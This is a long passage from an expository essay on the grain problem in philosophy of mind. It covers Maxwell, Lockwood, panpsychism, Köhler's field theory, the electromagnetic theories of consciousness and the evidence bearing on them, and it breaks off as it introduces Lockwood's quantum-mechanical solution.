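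A more cautious Russellian monist could say that experience depends on the hidden nature of matter without revealing it accurately. That would make the mismatch easier to explain, but it would weaken Russell's claim that we learn through introspection what some physical events are like in themselves. For Lockwood, that claim is much of Russellian monism's appeal.

### Maxwell's answer to Kripke

Maxwell defended Russell's view in *Rigid Designators and Mind-Brain Identity*, a chapter of C. Wade Savage's collection *Perception and Cognition* (1978). Most of the chapter is a reply to the American philosopher Saul Kripke, who had argued that a pain cannot be a brain state.

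Kripke began from the principle that nothing could have failed to be identical to itself. If heat is the motion of molecules, then there could not have been one without the other. Kripke held that people who think they can imagine molecular motion without heat are really imagining molecular motion that gives nobody a sensation of heat. He thought this explanation does not work for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. So if certain nerve fibres, called C-fibres, could have been stimulated without pain, then pain is not the stimulation of C-fibres.

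Maxwell accepted the principle but thought Kripke had overlooked a way to be mistaken about the brain event. Scientists identify a brain event by its causes and effects among the neurons. A different event could have had those causes and effects, just as someone other than Edison could have invented the light bulb. Someone who imagines C-fibre activity without pain is therefore imagining a different event with the causes and effects that pain actually has. On this account, the actual event had to be a pain, but it could have had other causes and effects, in which case it would not have been a brain event.

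Maxwell illustrated the idea with a diagram in which circles stand for events and arrows for causal connections. Replacing one event with another kind of event but keeping the arrows the same gives a different causal network with the same causal structure. He thought neurophysiologists discover the causal connections but learn almost nothing about what the events are, so some of the events may be pains or feelings of joy.

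This is a version of structural realism, the view that scientific theories describe the structure of the unobserved world but not its intrinsic nature. Maxwell applied it even to an electron's charge. Physicists can give the amount of charge as 4.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ electrostatic units, but he held that they still identify charge only by what it does.

Like Sellars in his later work, Maxwell preferred to describe the world in terms of what happens rather than what things there are. His "pure events", such as a twinge of pain or a fluctuation in a gravitational field, need not happen to any object, and so resemble Sellars's absolute processes. However, Maxwell thought pains occupy places in the causal network that neurophysiologists already recognize, while Sellars expected sensings to be something that a physics of lifeless matter had left out.

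Maxwell thought that the main objection to identifying experiences with brain events was that the two seem to have nothing in common. He recalled Benson Mates remarking that one might as well identify a quadratic equation with a billy goat. Materialists usually answer by questioning how well people know their own experiences, but Maxwell questioned how well anyone knows brain events. If scientists know only the structure of brain events, nobody knows enough to say that the intrinsic nature of those events is unlike pain.

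### Why smoothness is different

Maxwell saw that this answer does not work for the grain of experience. Being continuous and being made of separate pieces are both structural properties, and he thought physics describes structure. The organization chart leaves open whether the treasurer has red hair. But if a visitor believes that one person runs the whole office and the chart shows forty equal partners, either the visitor or the chart is wrong. Similarly, physics may leave open whether a brain event is pink, but it seems to settle whether a collection of separate ions is an unbroken expanse.

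Maxwell called this difficulty "genuine and crucial" and credited it to Sellars and Meehl. He thought that without good reason to expect a solution, we have no good reason to expect experiences to turn out to be brain events.

Maxwell's version needs fewer assumptions than Sellars's. Sellars had to show that being pink cannot consist of facts about colourless things, whereas Maxwell needed only the obvious point that nothing can be both continuous and discontinuous in the same respect. But he also needed the experience to be continuous, not just to have no gaps that the person notices, and he did not argue for this. Elsewhere in the chapter he said that people's knowledge of their own experiences is neither complete nor infallible, and he could have used that to question whether a red expanse in experience is as continuous as it seems.

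### Structure of middle size

Maxwell hoped instead that physicists would find the missing structure. Their knowledge of the physical world is indirect and incomplete, and they had not combined quantum theory with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. He suspected they might be missing structures between the very small and the very large, and that this "middle-sized" realm might be where mental and physical structure coincide. He also mentioned the possibility, within known physics, that an experience might have the same structure as a fluctuation in an electric or magnetic field.

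Maxwell was encouraged by the neuroscientist Karl Pribram and his colleagues, who compared memory to a hologram. Each part of a holographic plate stores information about the whole scene, so half a plate still produces a complete but less sharp image. Pribram thought that the brain might spread memories over many cells in a similar way. Maxwell liked this theory because Pribram and his colleagues were looking for one structure that would belong both to a mental function and to a brain process, though he did not predict that the theory would succeed.

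Maxwell claimed that the success of such a theory would strongly support the identity of mind and brain, while a single failure would count only slightly against it. He compared this with other searches in science, including the detection of the neutrino. The asymmetry is reasonable, since a failed theory may just be the wrong one, and he accepted that repeated failures would add up. But his proposal is so vague about what middle-sized structure would look like that it is hard to see what would count as a failure.

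The gap Maxwell pointed to in physics also doesn't seem to be at intermediate scales. Physicists generally expect quantum theory and gravity to conflict at lengths of around 10⁻³⁵ metres. The body of a neuron is roughly 10⁻⁵ metres across, 10³⁰ times larger. Scientists already study the proteins, membranes and whole cells that lie between atoms and everyday objects in size, and they have not found the kind of structure Maxwell wanted.

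Lockwood objects that the proposal is unclear in a more basic way, and presents Maxwell with a dilemma. Middle-sized structure may be only the familiar small-scale structure described in less detail, as a crowd is many people described in less detail. In that case, nobody has explained how a person directly aware of her brain activity could be aware of the middle-sized structure but not of any of its smaller parts.

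The alternative is that middle-sized structure involves emergent qualities. By this Lockwood means qualities that appear only when enough constituents combine in a sufficiently complex way, and that differ in kind from anything found in smaller or simpler groups. They would also bring new behaviour, so a theory that correctly predicted what small groups do would begin to fail for large ones. Lockwood does not object in principle to such qualities, and he thinks consciousness is probably emergent in this sense. But he doubts that emergence could explain smoothness, because he would expect the emergent qualities to be distributed as unevenly as the particles that produce them.

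The dilemma is less damaging than it looks, because its first half relies on Lockwood's assumption about liquidity, that nobody can be directly aware of a large-scale feature without being aware of what underlies it. Later in the same paper, he suggests that the priority of small-scale structure may be a dogma, and he rejects it in his own solution, which uses quantum mechanics.

If larger structures are as real as smaller ones, Maxwell can accept that middle-sized structure is ordinary structure described in less detail. He would still have to explain why consciousness is confined to one level. A brain contains totals and averages over pairs of ions, single cells and whole hemispheres, and a person who hears a violin note is not aware of all of them.

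### A flawless note

Lockwood distinguishes three differences between experience and the brain, including the one that concerned Maxwell, smoothness. He illustrates smoothness with a faultless violin note of the kind people associate with Yehudi Menuhin. While someone listens to it, electrical potentials change in billions of neurons, sodium and potassium ions cross cell membranes, and neurotransmitter molecules drift between cells. Lockwood asks how so much irregular activity could amount to such a simple sound.

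The example shows that the problem extends beyond colour and things that seem spread out in space, and that it doesn't require ultimate homogeneity. The A above middle C has 440 vibrations a second, so a burst of it lasting two thousandths of a second contains less than one vibration and sounds like a click. Lockwood need not decide whether such a short stretch has a pitch when it is part of a longer note, because he needs to claim only that the note, as heard, has far fewer parts and irregularities than the activity in the listener's auditory cortex.

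### A different shape

If experience were only a less detailed version of brain activity, it should keep the brain's overall arrangement, as a map without the smaller streets still shows the shape of a town. Lockwood argues that it doesn't. Everything physiologists describe has a position in three-dimensional space. Experience also includes spaces, such as the visual field, but each belongs to one of the senses and represents part of the outside world. There is no single felt space in which a chord, an itch and the view from a window are arranged like the corresponding activity in the brain.

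Lockwood borrows a comparison from John Foster, a British philosopher who defended dualism in *The Immaterial Self* (1991). A Russellian monist treats the physical description of the brain as a set of holes for experience to fill, and Foster objects that experiences are pegs of the wrong shape.

Each side of the brain receives signals about the opposite half of the visual field. If a person looks at the middle of a rope stretched across her view, the cells in early visual cortex that respond to its two halves are in different hemispheres, but she sees no break in the rope.

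A Russellian monist can reply that the match need not involve distance. On Russell's view, people know physical space, too, only by its structure, so some other relation between brain events could correspond to being side by side in experience. Nerve fibres join the two hemispheres, and cells far apart in the skull may be closely connected. Maxwell could readily accept this, since his diagram showed causes, not positions. This is a good answer to the rope example, but it is incomplete until someone says which connections matter. A typical neuron in the cortex has thousands, and most seem to have no counterpart in what a person sees.

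### Sunsets from black and white paint

The remaining difference is that experiences vary far more than their physical ingredients. Seeing a flash is nothing like hearing a bang, yet neurons in the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are much the same kind of cell, and Lockwood says that both carry information in how fast they fire. The ingredients are even more alike in fundamental physics. In superstring theory, which is Lockwood's example, everything consists of tiny vibrating loops. He finds it as hard to see how such ingredients could produce the variety of experience as to see how an artist could paint a Turner sunset with only black and white paint.

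An artist can mix infinitely many greys from black and white, because the proportion of white can be any number from 0 to 1. But these greys all lie on a single line from black to white, whereas colours vary in three dimensions (hue, saturation and lightness), so mixing greys more finely does not bring the artist closer to red.

A functionalist would say that sight and hearing differ because of how the cells are connected, and experimental evidence supports at least part of this. In 2000, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Mriganka Sur reported on ferrets in which they had redirected signals from the eyes to the auditory pathway on one side of the brain soon after birth. They trained the ferrets to respond one way to sounds and another way to lights that only the normal side could detect. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets gave the response they had learned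 for lights.

The experiment suggests that tissue that normally serves hearing can serve sight if it receives different signals. It does not show what the ferrets experienced. Lockwood could accept the result and still hold, as he does about functionalism in general, that causal roles may explain the mind's structure but not its felt qualities.

For a Russellian monist, though, the interchangeability of brain tissue is a difficulty, as Foster pointed out. If particles have richer natures than physicists need to mention, including some rudimentary form of colour, that might help explain how particles in the visual cortex make up an experience of red. But any electron can take the place of any other, and an atom now in the visual cortex could later be in the auditory cortex. If it brought its rudimentary colour with it, the sound of a violin should have some trace of colour, and the monist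 has to explain why it doesn't.

The opponent could say that an ingredient contributes colour only in certain arrangements. But then the arrangement explains much of why colour appears, and it is no longer clear why the ingredient had to be colour-like at all.

### Experiences made of smaller experiences

Some Russellian monists go further and accept panpsychism, the view that fundamental physical entities such as electrons have experiences. If the only intrinsic natures anyone knows are those of experiences, perhaps all intrinsic natures are of that kind. The philosopher David Chalmers explains the most developed version in *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*. On this version, the things that have mass, charge and the other basic properties physicists describe are tiny experiences, which also make up human experiences. One advantage over Sellars's remedy is that a person's pain can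 affect her behaviour without any new laws. The pain has effects because the tiny experiences that make it up do, and physicists already know about those effects.

The combination problem is to explain how tiny experiences could make up a human one. Chalmers quotes William James, who stated the difficulty in the 1890s. James imagined packing a hundred feelings as closely together as possible. Each would remain the feeling it was, and if a feeling belonging to the whole group appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and an entirely new fact. James also imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a twelve-word sentence. However hard they concentrated, nobody would be thinking the whole sentence.

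Chalmers treats Maxwell's and Lockwood's grain problem as part of the combination problem. It is the question of why people experience an even red and not a jagged array of different qualities. He also names Lockwood's other two difficulties. The palette problem is how a handful of basic qualities could yield all the colours, sounds, smells and tastes that people experience, and the structural mismatch problem is why human experience is not arranged like a brain.

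Panpsychism makes the structural mismatch worse. A materialist can say that the brain's representation of a scene need not be arranged like the scene. But if tiny experiences are the intrinsic natures of particles, they must be related to one another much as the particles are. We would then expect their combination to have the structure of brain tissue, but a person looking at a field experiences something with the structure of a field. Chalmers allows panpsychists to appeal to physical relations between the tiny experiences as well as to the experiences themselves, but he still thinks the problems are very hard. He adds that a solution to one of them may be incompatible with solutions to the others, and that no proposal has won much support.

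### Blended qualities

Roelofs (2014), in *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem*, tries to solve the palette problem for panpsychists. One option is a large palette, where the basic qualities include every colour, sound and smell. This requires hundreds of basic qualities, far more than there are basic properties in physics. Roelofs prefers a small palette, whose few qualities blend to produce the rest. In a blend, a person has the resulting quality simply because she has the ingredients in the right relation. The ingredients remain, and the result is nothing over and above them.

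Experiencing pink may be an example, if it consists in experiencing red and white together at the same place. Pain may be another. Neuropsychologists have found that the unpleasantness of pain can occur without the sensation of its location and kind, and vice versa. Yet the two ordinarily go together so seamlessly that people are surprised to learn they can occur separately.

James denied that tastes combine in this way, saying that neither the sourness of lemon nor the sweetness of sugar is present in the taste of lemonade. Roelofs answers that "experiencing sourness" can mean having sourness as the whole of one's taste experience or as part of it. A person drinking lemonade does not experience sourness in the first sense, but she may still experience it in the second. Similarly, a litre of water does not fill a two-litre jug, but it may be part of the water that does.

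The British philosopher Colin McGinn raises a more difficult objection, pointing out that nobody can get pains out of experiences of colour, or emotions out of thoughts. Roelofs agrees that no set of familiar qualities would be enough and suggests that the basic ones are unfamiliar. Experiencing red might be a blend of two qualities that people always have together and so can never imagine separately. Roelofs compares these people to someone who knows what a spider looks like and what it is to find something adorable, but is too afraid of spiders to imagine finding one adorable.

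People also fail to notice ingredients that are there. Roelofs cites Dennett's example of a guitar chord, which may sound simple until the listener learns to pick out its notes. If people can't pick out the basic qualities, they may fail to notice that colours and sounds share them. This also provides an answer to Foster, since the shared ingredients would be neither colours nor sounds, and the brain's structure would determine which blends occur where.

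Roelofs shows that the apparent simplicity of red is weak evidence that it has no ingredients. But Roelofs claims only that nothing rules out the small palette, and a theory whose basic qualities nobody can identify is very hard to test. The examples also give limited support to panpsychism, because when red and white blend into pink, or notes into a chord, one person already experiences all the ingredients. A panpsychist needs the experiences of many separate particles to blend into the experience of one person, and James's twelve men are a closer comparison for that than lemonade.

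Blending doesn't explain smoothness either. If pink is a blend of red and white, an evenly pink expanse requires an even distribution of both, and the panpsychist must still find that even distribution among neurons that fire at different times.

### Do conscious wholes need conscious parts?

Lockwood thinks the usual argument for attributing experiences, or some primitive forerunner of experience, to particles is mistaken. The argument is that people are conscious and consist of electrons and quarks, so electrons and quarks must have at least a rudimentary form of consciousness. He replies that they need only the ability to produce consciousness when enough of them combine in the right way. A key can open a certain lock because of its shape, but the shape is not a rudimentary kind of opening. Particles might similarly produce consciousness because of their ordinary properties, together with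 undiscovered laws.

This shows that the argument is invalid, but Lockwood's alternative has drawbacks that panpsychists hoped to avoid. We can work out from the shapes of a key and a lock that one will open the other, but we can't work out from the ordinary properties of electrons that a certain arrangement of them will be conscious. Lockwood therefore has to add basic laws linking such arrangements to consciousness. He also expects emergent qualities to bring new behaviour, so his alternative, like Sellars's remedy, requires conscious brains to depart from ordinary physics.

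Panpsychists who reject such laws have to show that, even without them, human experience follows from tiny experiences. Roelofs (2020) says that their explanations must be better than physicalist ones, and that critics doubt they are. We gain little by supposing that electrons have experiences if it is just as mysterious how simple minds combine into a complex one as how mindless particles make a mind.

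### Green's doubts about the argument

Before most of this debate, Michael Green examined three versions of the grain argument in *The Grain Objection* (1979) and found none of them convincing. He wrote it while visiting the research centre that Maxwell directed at the University of Minnesota.

He argues that the first version is plausible only on a non-direct theory of perception, which holds that a person sees a pink ice cube by being aware of something else, such as an image in her mind. If she is directly aware of the ice, then the ice is what seems pink and unbroken to her, and nobody has yet given a reason to look for anything pink and unbroken in her brain.

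Green calls the second version "semantic". He replies that we should not expect a materialist description of the world to convey everything that matters to human beings in a way they can readily recognize. For example, a complete chemical analysis of a wine does not convey what it is like to drink the wine, but this does not show that the analysis has left out an ingredient.

The third version is based on Maxwell's structural realism. Green accuses Maxwell of confusing the properties of experiences with objective properties. Green thinks it is a more serious problem that nobody defending the argument has explained what "structure" means without relying on a perceiver's point of view. People learn words such as "smooth" and "grainy" from how things look and feel. A mathematician can define continuity without mentioning how anything looks, but then it is not obvious that a red expanse in experience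 is continuous in that sense, and people's reports cannot settle whether it is.

Anyone who claims that an experience and a brain process match in structure must also specify which relations count. The mathematician Max Newman pointed out in 1928, criticizing Russell, that a claim about structure otherwise has very little content. Three pebbles have the same structure as a low, a middle and a high note if we can list the pebbles in any order we like. Maxwell was better placed than Russell to answer this objection, because he restricted structure largely to causal connections. But nobody hears one note as the cause of another merely because it is higher. Maxwell would have to explain which causal connections in the brain correspond to relations such as being higher in pitch, and why those connections do.

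Green concluded that the real difficulty for materialism is the existence of sentience, whatever its structure, and that sentience seems to require some kind of emergence. Lockwood later agreed that consciousness is probably emergent, and he thought emergence might explain why sunsets and violin notes differ so much in quality. But he did not think it would solve the grain problem, because the note's emergent quality would have to be smooth even though the neurons that produce it fire in separate impulses.

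## A ring of active brain cells and a continuous field

Lockwood uses an example to explain why he doubts that emergence would supply the missing smoothness. Suppose separate centres of electrical activity form a ring in a woman's brain while she sees an unbroken circle. People can recognize a ring of black dots as a circle while still seeing the dots, but she sees no dots. The active centres might produce an emergent field in the space around them. If this field were continuous, even and bounded in the same way as the circle, she might see the circle by being aware of the field. To keep the example concrete, Lockwood pretends that distances in the visual field correspond to distances in the cortex.

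He imagines an unknown kind of field, but an ordinary electric field is worth trying first, because active neurons certainly produce one. A field has a value at every point in a region, much as the air in a room has a temperature everywhere, so an electric field extends through the gaps between the neurons that produce it. It also belongs to known physics, unlike Sellars's pink processes.

### How even the field would be

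Take N equal point charges at equal intervals round a ring of radius R, and measure the voltage along a parallel ring at a distance d above them. The voltage is slightly higher above each charge than above each gap, so it ripples. Neighbouring charges are 2πR/N apart, and by the laws of electrostatics a ripple with that spacing shrinks with distance roughly as

exp(−2πd / (2πR/N)) = exp(−Nd/R)

For 100 charges and a distance of a tenth of the radius, the formula gives exp(−10), or about 4.5 parts in 100,000. This is only the rough size of the ripple, because the exact size depends on what one measures. A full calculation shows that the voltage varies by about 1.6 parts in 100,000 between its highest and lowest values, while the strength of the field, which determines the force on a charge, varies by about 70. Doubling the number of charges reduces the rough estimate to two parts in a billion,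 but no finite number removes the ripple.

This evenness depends on the charges being equal. If one of the 100 lost its charge, the voltage above it would fall by about 7 per cent, thousands of times more than the ripple. Real neurons differ in strength and spacing and fire at different times, so the calculation illustrates an ideal case and does not estimate the ripple in a brain.

A field that smooths over the gaps between cells also blurs any detail of the same size. But in the part of the visual cortex that serves the centre of gaze, the finest detail people can see, about one arcminute, corresponds to roughly a third of a millimetre of cortex, while neighbouring cells are only a few hundredths of a millimetre apart. A field a tenth of a millimetre from the cells could therefore smooth over the gaps between them and still keep some of the detail.

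### Köhler's currents

Long before Lockwood, the German psychologist Wolfgang Köhler (1887–1967) proposed that electrical processes in the brain have the same form as what people perceive. Köhler helped found Gestalt psychology, which emphasized that perceived wholes, such as melodies, have properties that do not follow from their parts. In a 1920 book, he argued that such wholes also occur in ordinary physics. For example, charge added at one point on a metal object spreads over the surface in a way that depends on the object's whole shape.

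According to Neisser (2002), in *Wolfgang Köhler*, Köhler believed that mind and brain are identical, and that the structure of experience must therefore mirror the structure of brain activity, a principle he called psychophysical isomorphism. In his words, experienced order in space is "structurally identical with a functional order in the distribution of underlying brain processes". He thought these processes were electric currents flowing across the visual cortex, through and between its cells. His principle requires the currents to match the structure of the scene a person sees, but it does not require any current to be pink.

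Köhler looked for evidence in illusions. A current can change the conductivity of the material it flows through, and so redirect later currents. He therefore expected that staring at one pattern for a long time would distort how the next one looked. He and Hans Wallach found such distortions, known as figural after-effects, including in depth perception and in other senses. Neisser calls them a real discovery but doubts that Köhler's currents are the best explanation.

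In 1949 Köhler and Richard Held reported recording currents through electrodes on the back of the scalp. When an object moved back and forth in front of a volunteer, the current changed direction in step with it. Köhler had predicted this, but it only weakly supports his theory. A moving object activates different cells in turn in the map-like early visual cortex, so the current at the scalp should change whether or not currents play any part in perception.

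### Gold, wire and mica

A better test is to disturb the currents and see whether perception changes. The American psychologist Karl Lashley did this with Kao Liang Chow and Josephine Semmes in 1951. They put strips of gold foil and gold pins into the visual cortex of monkeys. Gold conducts much better than brain tissue, so currents should have flowed through the metal instead, distorting any pattern they formed. The monkeys' vision showed no disturbance. Lashley and his colleagues concluded that currents of the kind Köhler proposed are not important in how the brain integrates its activity.

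The neuroscientist Roger Sperry had already investigated a related idea about movement. In *Horizontal Intracortical Organization in the Cerebral Control of Limb Movement*, he explains that many theorists presumed that "field forces" spreading across the cortex helped to coordinate the brain. In 1955 he and his colleagues published two experiments on vision in cats trained to distinguish a triangle from similar shapes. In one, they pushed pieces of tantalum wire into the visual cortex to divert currents. In the other, they inserted plates of mica, an insulator, to block them. The cats could still make fine distinctions between shapes, with little loss beyond what the tissue damage might explain.

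Berlucchi and Marzi (2024) point out in *Roger Sperry, the maverick brain scientist who was haunted by psyche* that Lashley, unlike Sperry, had found the field theory acceptable in advance. It fit his doubt that learning depends on particular connections between cells, which makes his negative result more persuasive.

Berlucchi and Marzi also describe a thought experiment of Sperry's in which the cell bodies in the cortex are moved to random places, while every connection and the time each signal takes stay the same. Sperry thought that a theory based on circuits would predict little or no disturbance. A field theory should predict a great deal, because neither the active cells nor the field around them would still form a ring. Nobody can do this to a brain, but gold, wire and mica are a crude substitute because they change the field and leave most of the connections intact.

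Lashley's gold may have diverted less current than he expected, because steady current does not pass easily from salty fluid into gold. Some current would also have flowed round the mica. Hunt and MacIver (2026) argue in *A historical review of ephaptic field research* that the brain's slowly varying fields fill the whole tissue, so Lashley's metal, which they describe as a disturbance at the surface, could not have removed them. MacIver first published this objection in 2022.

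This reply is weak because Köhler's theory requires the currents to have the right pattern, and a conductor can distort a pattern without removing the field. Lashley's pins and Sperry's wires and plates were also inside the cortex. The experiments are good evidence that an animal can recognize a shape without a precisely matching pattern of current, though they don't show that fields do nothing.

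Anatomy creates another difficulty for the ring. When a person looks at the centre of a circle, its two halves activate different hemispheres. The map in early visual cortex is also distorted, so each half activates a roughly straight band of cells. The field is therefore concentrated around two separate bands, while the person sees one closed circle. Köhler could answer that he claimed only a match in "functional" order, not in distance. But the field was appealing because it could fill the physical space between cells. If being side by side in experience corresponds to some relation between brain events other than nearness in space, filling that space no longer explains why the circle looks unbroken.

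### Electromagnetic theories of consciousness

Several scientists have revived the idea that experience belongs to the brain's electromagnetic field. *Building Blocks for the Development of a Self-Consistent Electromagnetic Field Theory* compares the main versions. The neurophysiologist Susan Pockett's version is closest to the ring example, since she identifies experiences with certain spatial patterns in the field. The geneticist Johnjoe McFadden instead holds that consciousness is what the information in the field is like from the inside, and that someone outside can read the same information without experiencing it. On either theory, whether a computer is conscious would depend on the fields around its chips and not just on its program.

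These theories are attractive mainly because they seem to solve the binding problem, which is how the activity of many separate cells can produce one experience. Each neuron contributes to the field at every point, and the contributions add up. Because only the total is present at each point, you can't tell from the voltage there which cells produced it. The information about the separate contributions remains only in the pattern across many points, so a field theorist still has to explain why the whole pattern is one experience.

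McFadden's theory also helps less with the grain problem than one might expect. Information about something smooth can be stored in something that is not smooth, so if experience is information in a field, the field's continuity does not explain why the circle looks unbroken. Pockett's theory makes better use of continuity because it identifies the experience with the field's spatial pattern, but this also makes it more vulnerable to the anatomical objection.

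A field also seems to unite too much. It weakens quickly with distance but has no edge, so the fields of two people sitting together overlap. McFadden has suggested that the fluid around the brain conducts well enough to shield it from outside fields. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *Don't forget the boundary problem!*, accept that this may explain why people don't share experiences. But they also want to explain why an experience has a sharp boundary at all, which a gradually fading field doesn't provide, and why it is the size of a person's experience rather than a cell's or a crowd's.

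Gómez-Emilsson and Percy look for a boundary in the field's topology, the features that survive stretching and bending, such as the hole in a doughnut. Field lines can form closed loops, and they suggest that these loops might temporarily enclose a pocket of the field, much as twisting a balloon closes off part of it. They propose that every such pocket has its own point of view. A typical human pocket might be several centimetres across and last a few milliseconds. A person would seem to have one continuous experience because successive pockets include activity from the brain areas that hold recent memories.

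Topology has the advantage of not depending on how fast an observer is moving, whereas in relativity observers can disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. The theory also implies very many short-lived points of view in and around each person. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this and compare these points of view to the trillions of cells in a human body that nobody notices.

The physics of the pockets is harder to accept. Magnetic field lines nearly always form closed loops, including those around a bar magnet, yet other fields pass through them. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's clearest examples of closed electromagnetic structures are knotted beams of light, but light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, while brain fields mostly vary less than a thousand times a second. At a thousand cycles a second, a wave entering grey matter would travel about 30 metres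 before its strength fell to 37 per cent of its initial value, so it is hard to see what could confine the field to a few centimetres. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy present the proposal as a concept for simulation and experiment, not as an established mechanism.

Even if such pockets exist, they would determine where an experience ends but would not explain the shapes and colours within it. A circle and a triangle, for example, have the same topology because either can be bent into the other, but people and Sperry's cats easily tell them apart.

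### Whether brain fields affect firing

Neurons control speech, so if an experience is a field, people can talk about it only if the field affects neurons. There is now good evidence that neurons influence one another through the surrounding field without a direct connection, an effect called ephaptic coupling.

Hunt and MacIver, who favour field theories, describe a 2010 study in which fields of only 0.5 volts per metre altered activity in slices of cortex. In a 2019 experiment, slow waves crossed a cut 0.4 millimetres wide in a slice of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, even though no synapse could have carried them across. Research published in 2024 showed that rodent and human neurons tend to fire in time with applied fields. Excitatory cells followed both slow and fast fields, while two types of inhibitory cell mainly followed fast ones.

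*Effects of Extracellular Resistance on Neuronal Sensitivity Under Weak Alternating Electric Field* (2026) reports simulations that agree with earlier experiments on brain slices, in which fields of 1 to 2 volts per metre changed neurons' voltages and rhythms without directly making them fire. *The goo that binds us* (2026), which argues for a field theory, cites models in which fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre shift the timing of impulses by 1 to 3 milliseconds, and gives 1 to 10 volts per metre as the range measured in living brains. Many models calculate the neurons' activity and the field separately, but the model in *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons* (Jæger and Tveito, 2026) calculates them together, so that each affects the other.

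These effects are mostly small. A field of 1 volt per metre usually changes the voltage across a neuron's membrane by a few tenths of a millivolt at most, while a resting neuron needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. The field therefore mainly affects cells that are about to fire anyway.

Stronger effects occur where anatomy concentrates the current. In the cerebellum, the endings of basket cells wrap round the place where a Purkinje cell starts its impulses. *Annihilation of action potentials induces electrical coupling between neurons* (2025) models this arrangement. When an impulse reaches the end of the basket cell and dies out, its field quickly inhibits the Purkinje cell, and may then excite it about half a millisecond later. This is a convincing example of ephaptic coupling but poor evidence that fields are conscious, because the coupling links particular neighbouring cells,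 much as a synapse does, and people born without a cerebellum are still conscious.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider the weakness of brain fields an advantage. Most of what the brain does is unconscious, and people make relatively few conscious decisions, so perhaps the field matters only when the brain is finely balanced between two options. That might explain how a field could tip a choice, but not how a woman can report that a circle has no gaps. A neuron responds to differences in voltage along its own membrane, not to the evenness of a whole ring. Information about the ring could reach her speech only if many neurons each responded to a small part of the field and other cells then combined their signals, so her report would still depend on separate cells.

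Fields applied from outside the head provide another test of Pockett's theory. Hunt and MacIver describe evidence that weak currents through the scalp can produce fields in the brain about as strong as its natural ones. If the theory is right, adding such a field should change a person's experience directly, even before any neuron changes its firing. Yet once the initial tingling of the scalp fades, volunteers often can't tell whether the current is on. Pockett could reasonably reply that a steady, nearly uniform addition leaves the important patterns unchanged, but she would then need to specify which patterns are important so that experimenters could try disturbing them.

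Evidence that fields affect how neurons fire removes the objection to field theories that the field is a mere by-product of neural activity. But it does little to show that experience is a field. Temperature also affects how neurons fire, and we don't conclude from this that experience is a pattern of temperature.

### No known field is perfectly even

Lockwood rejects the emergent field because it would have to be perfectly smooth and homogeneous although its sources are not. He says no field known to science is like this, and that quantum mechanics rules it out. In quantum theory, a field has no exact value at a point. Only its average over a region is defined, and that average fluctuates more as the region gets smaller.

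He is right about known fields, and classical physics is enough to show it. The ring calculation treated the surroundings as empty space, but real brain tissue is full of charged ions. A single sodium ion in water produces a field of about ten million volts per metre at a distance of one nanometre, roughly a million times stronger than the fields physiologists measure between neurons. Those measurements average over enormous numbers of ions. The even field around the ring therefore leaves out detail, just as the grey of a newspaper photograph leaves out the separate dots of ink.

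But the woman in the example sees an unbroken circle, and something can be unbroken without being even. A garden hose, for example, can vary in thickness without having a gap. In classical physics, an electric field has no gaps and no smallest parts, whether or not it is even. So if the only puzzle were how separate cells could produce something continuous, an ordinary field would solve it. Lockwood needs the stronger requirement of evenness only if the circle also looks equally bright or equally pink all the way round.

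A field theorist may say that the circle only seems perfectly even. People usually need a difference of about 1 per cent to notice that one patch is brighter than another, so they could hardly notice a ripple of a few parts in 100,000. Dennett and Rosenthal could accept that answer, but they would explain why the circle seems to have no gaps in the same way, so they do not need the field.

Lockwood, who does need something in the brain to be even, could allow that the woman's experience ripples slightly without her noticing. Missing that ripple would be a much smaller mistake than missing a hundred separate dots, so the field would at least reduce the mismatch. But he would then have to give up the claim that the experience is exactly as even as it seems.

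A field theorist also faces Maxwell's problem of explaining why consciousness is confined to one level. The ring's field is nearly even at a distance, bumpy close to the cells, and still more irregular among the ions. Electromagnetic theory describes the field at every distance but does not specify one at which the woman would experience it.

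## A brain described by different observables

Lockwood's own solution is to deny that the brain has one basic level of detail that experience leaves out. He thinks the mismatch between experience and the brain looks worse than it is because people make some natural but doubtful assumptions. They suppose that consciousness picks out a region of the brain, though it might pick out only some of the region's features. They suppose that everything a person experiences together happens in the brain at one instant. They also suppose that only the smallest structures are fundamental, which he denies on the basis of quantum mechanics.

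### One state, two descriptions

Physicists describe a quantum state with a list of numbers, called components, that depends on the axes they choose. We can describe a straight walk in the same way. A walk that ends three kilometres east and four kilometres north of its start has components of three and four kilometres on axes that point east and north. If we turn the axes so that one points along the route, the same walk has components of five kilometres and zero.

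Take a particle that can be at any of four sites. Its state has a component for each site, and the square of a component is the probability of finding the particle there. If the particle spreads evenly over the sites, its state can be

(1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2)

which gives a probability of 1/4 at each site. Physicists can also describe the particle in terms of waves. On four sites, four wave patterns are enough:

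| Wave | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |
| D | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

We find a state's component for a wave by multiplying the two lists site by site and adding the results. For wave A, each of the four products is 1/4, so the total is 1. For each of the other waves, two of the products are negative, so the total is 0. The state is therefore (1, 0, 0, 0) in terms of waves, a single element, although it is spread over four elements in terms of sites. Conversely, a particle that is certainly at site 1 is (1, 0, 0, 0) in terms of sites but (1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2) in terms of waves.

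An observable is a measurable quantity of a system, and each observable has its own set of axes. If the state points along one of these axes, a measurement is certain to give that axis's value. Otherwise the theory gives only probabilities. Observables are compatible if they can have exact values together. Site and wave are incompatible here because no state of the particle makes both certain.

In the mid-1920s, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger published versions of quantum mechanics that seemed to be rivals until Schrödinger found that they were essentially equivalent. According to Lockwood, the two versions looked different largely because Heisenberg had used the axes for energy and Schrödinger had used the axes for position.

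### Experience as a set of values

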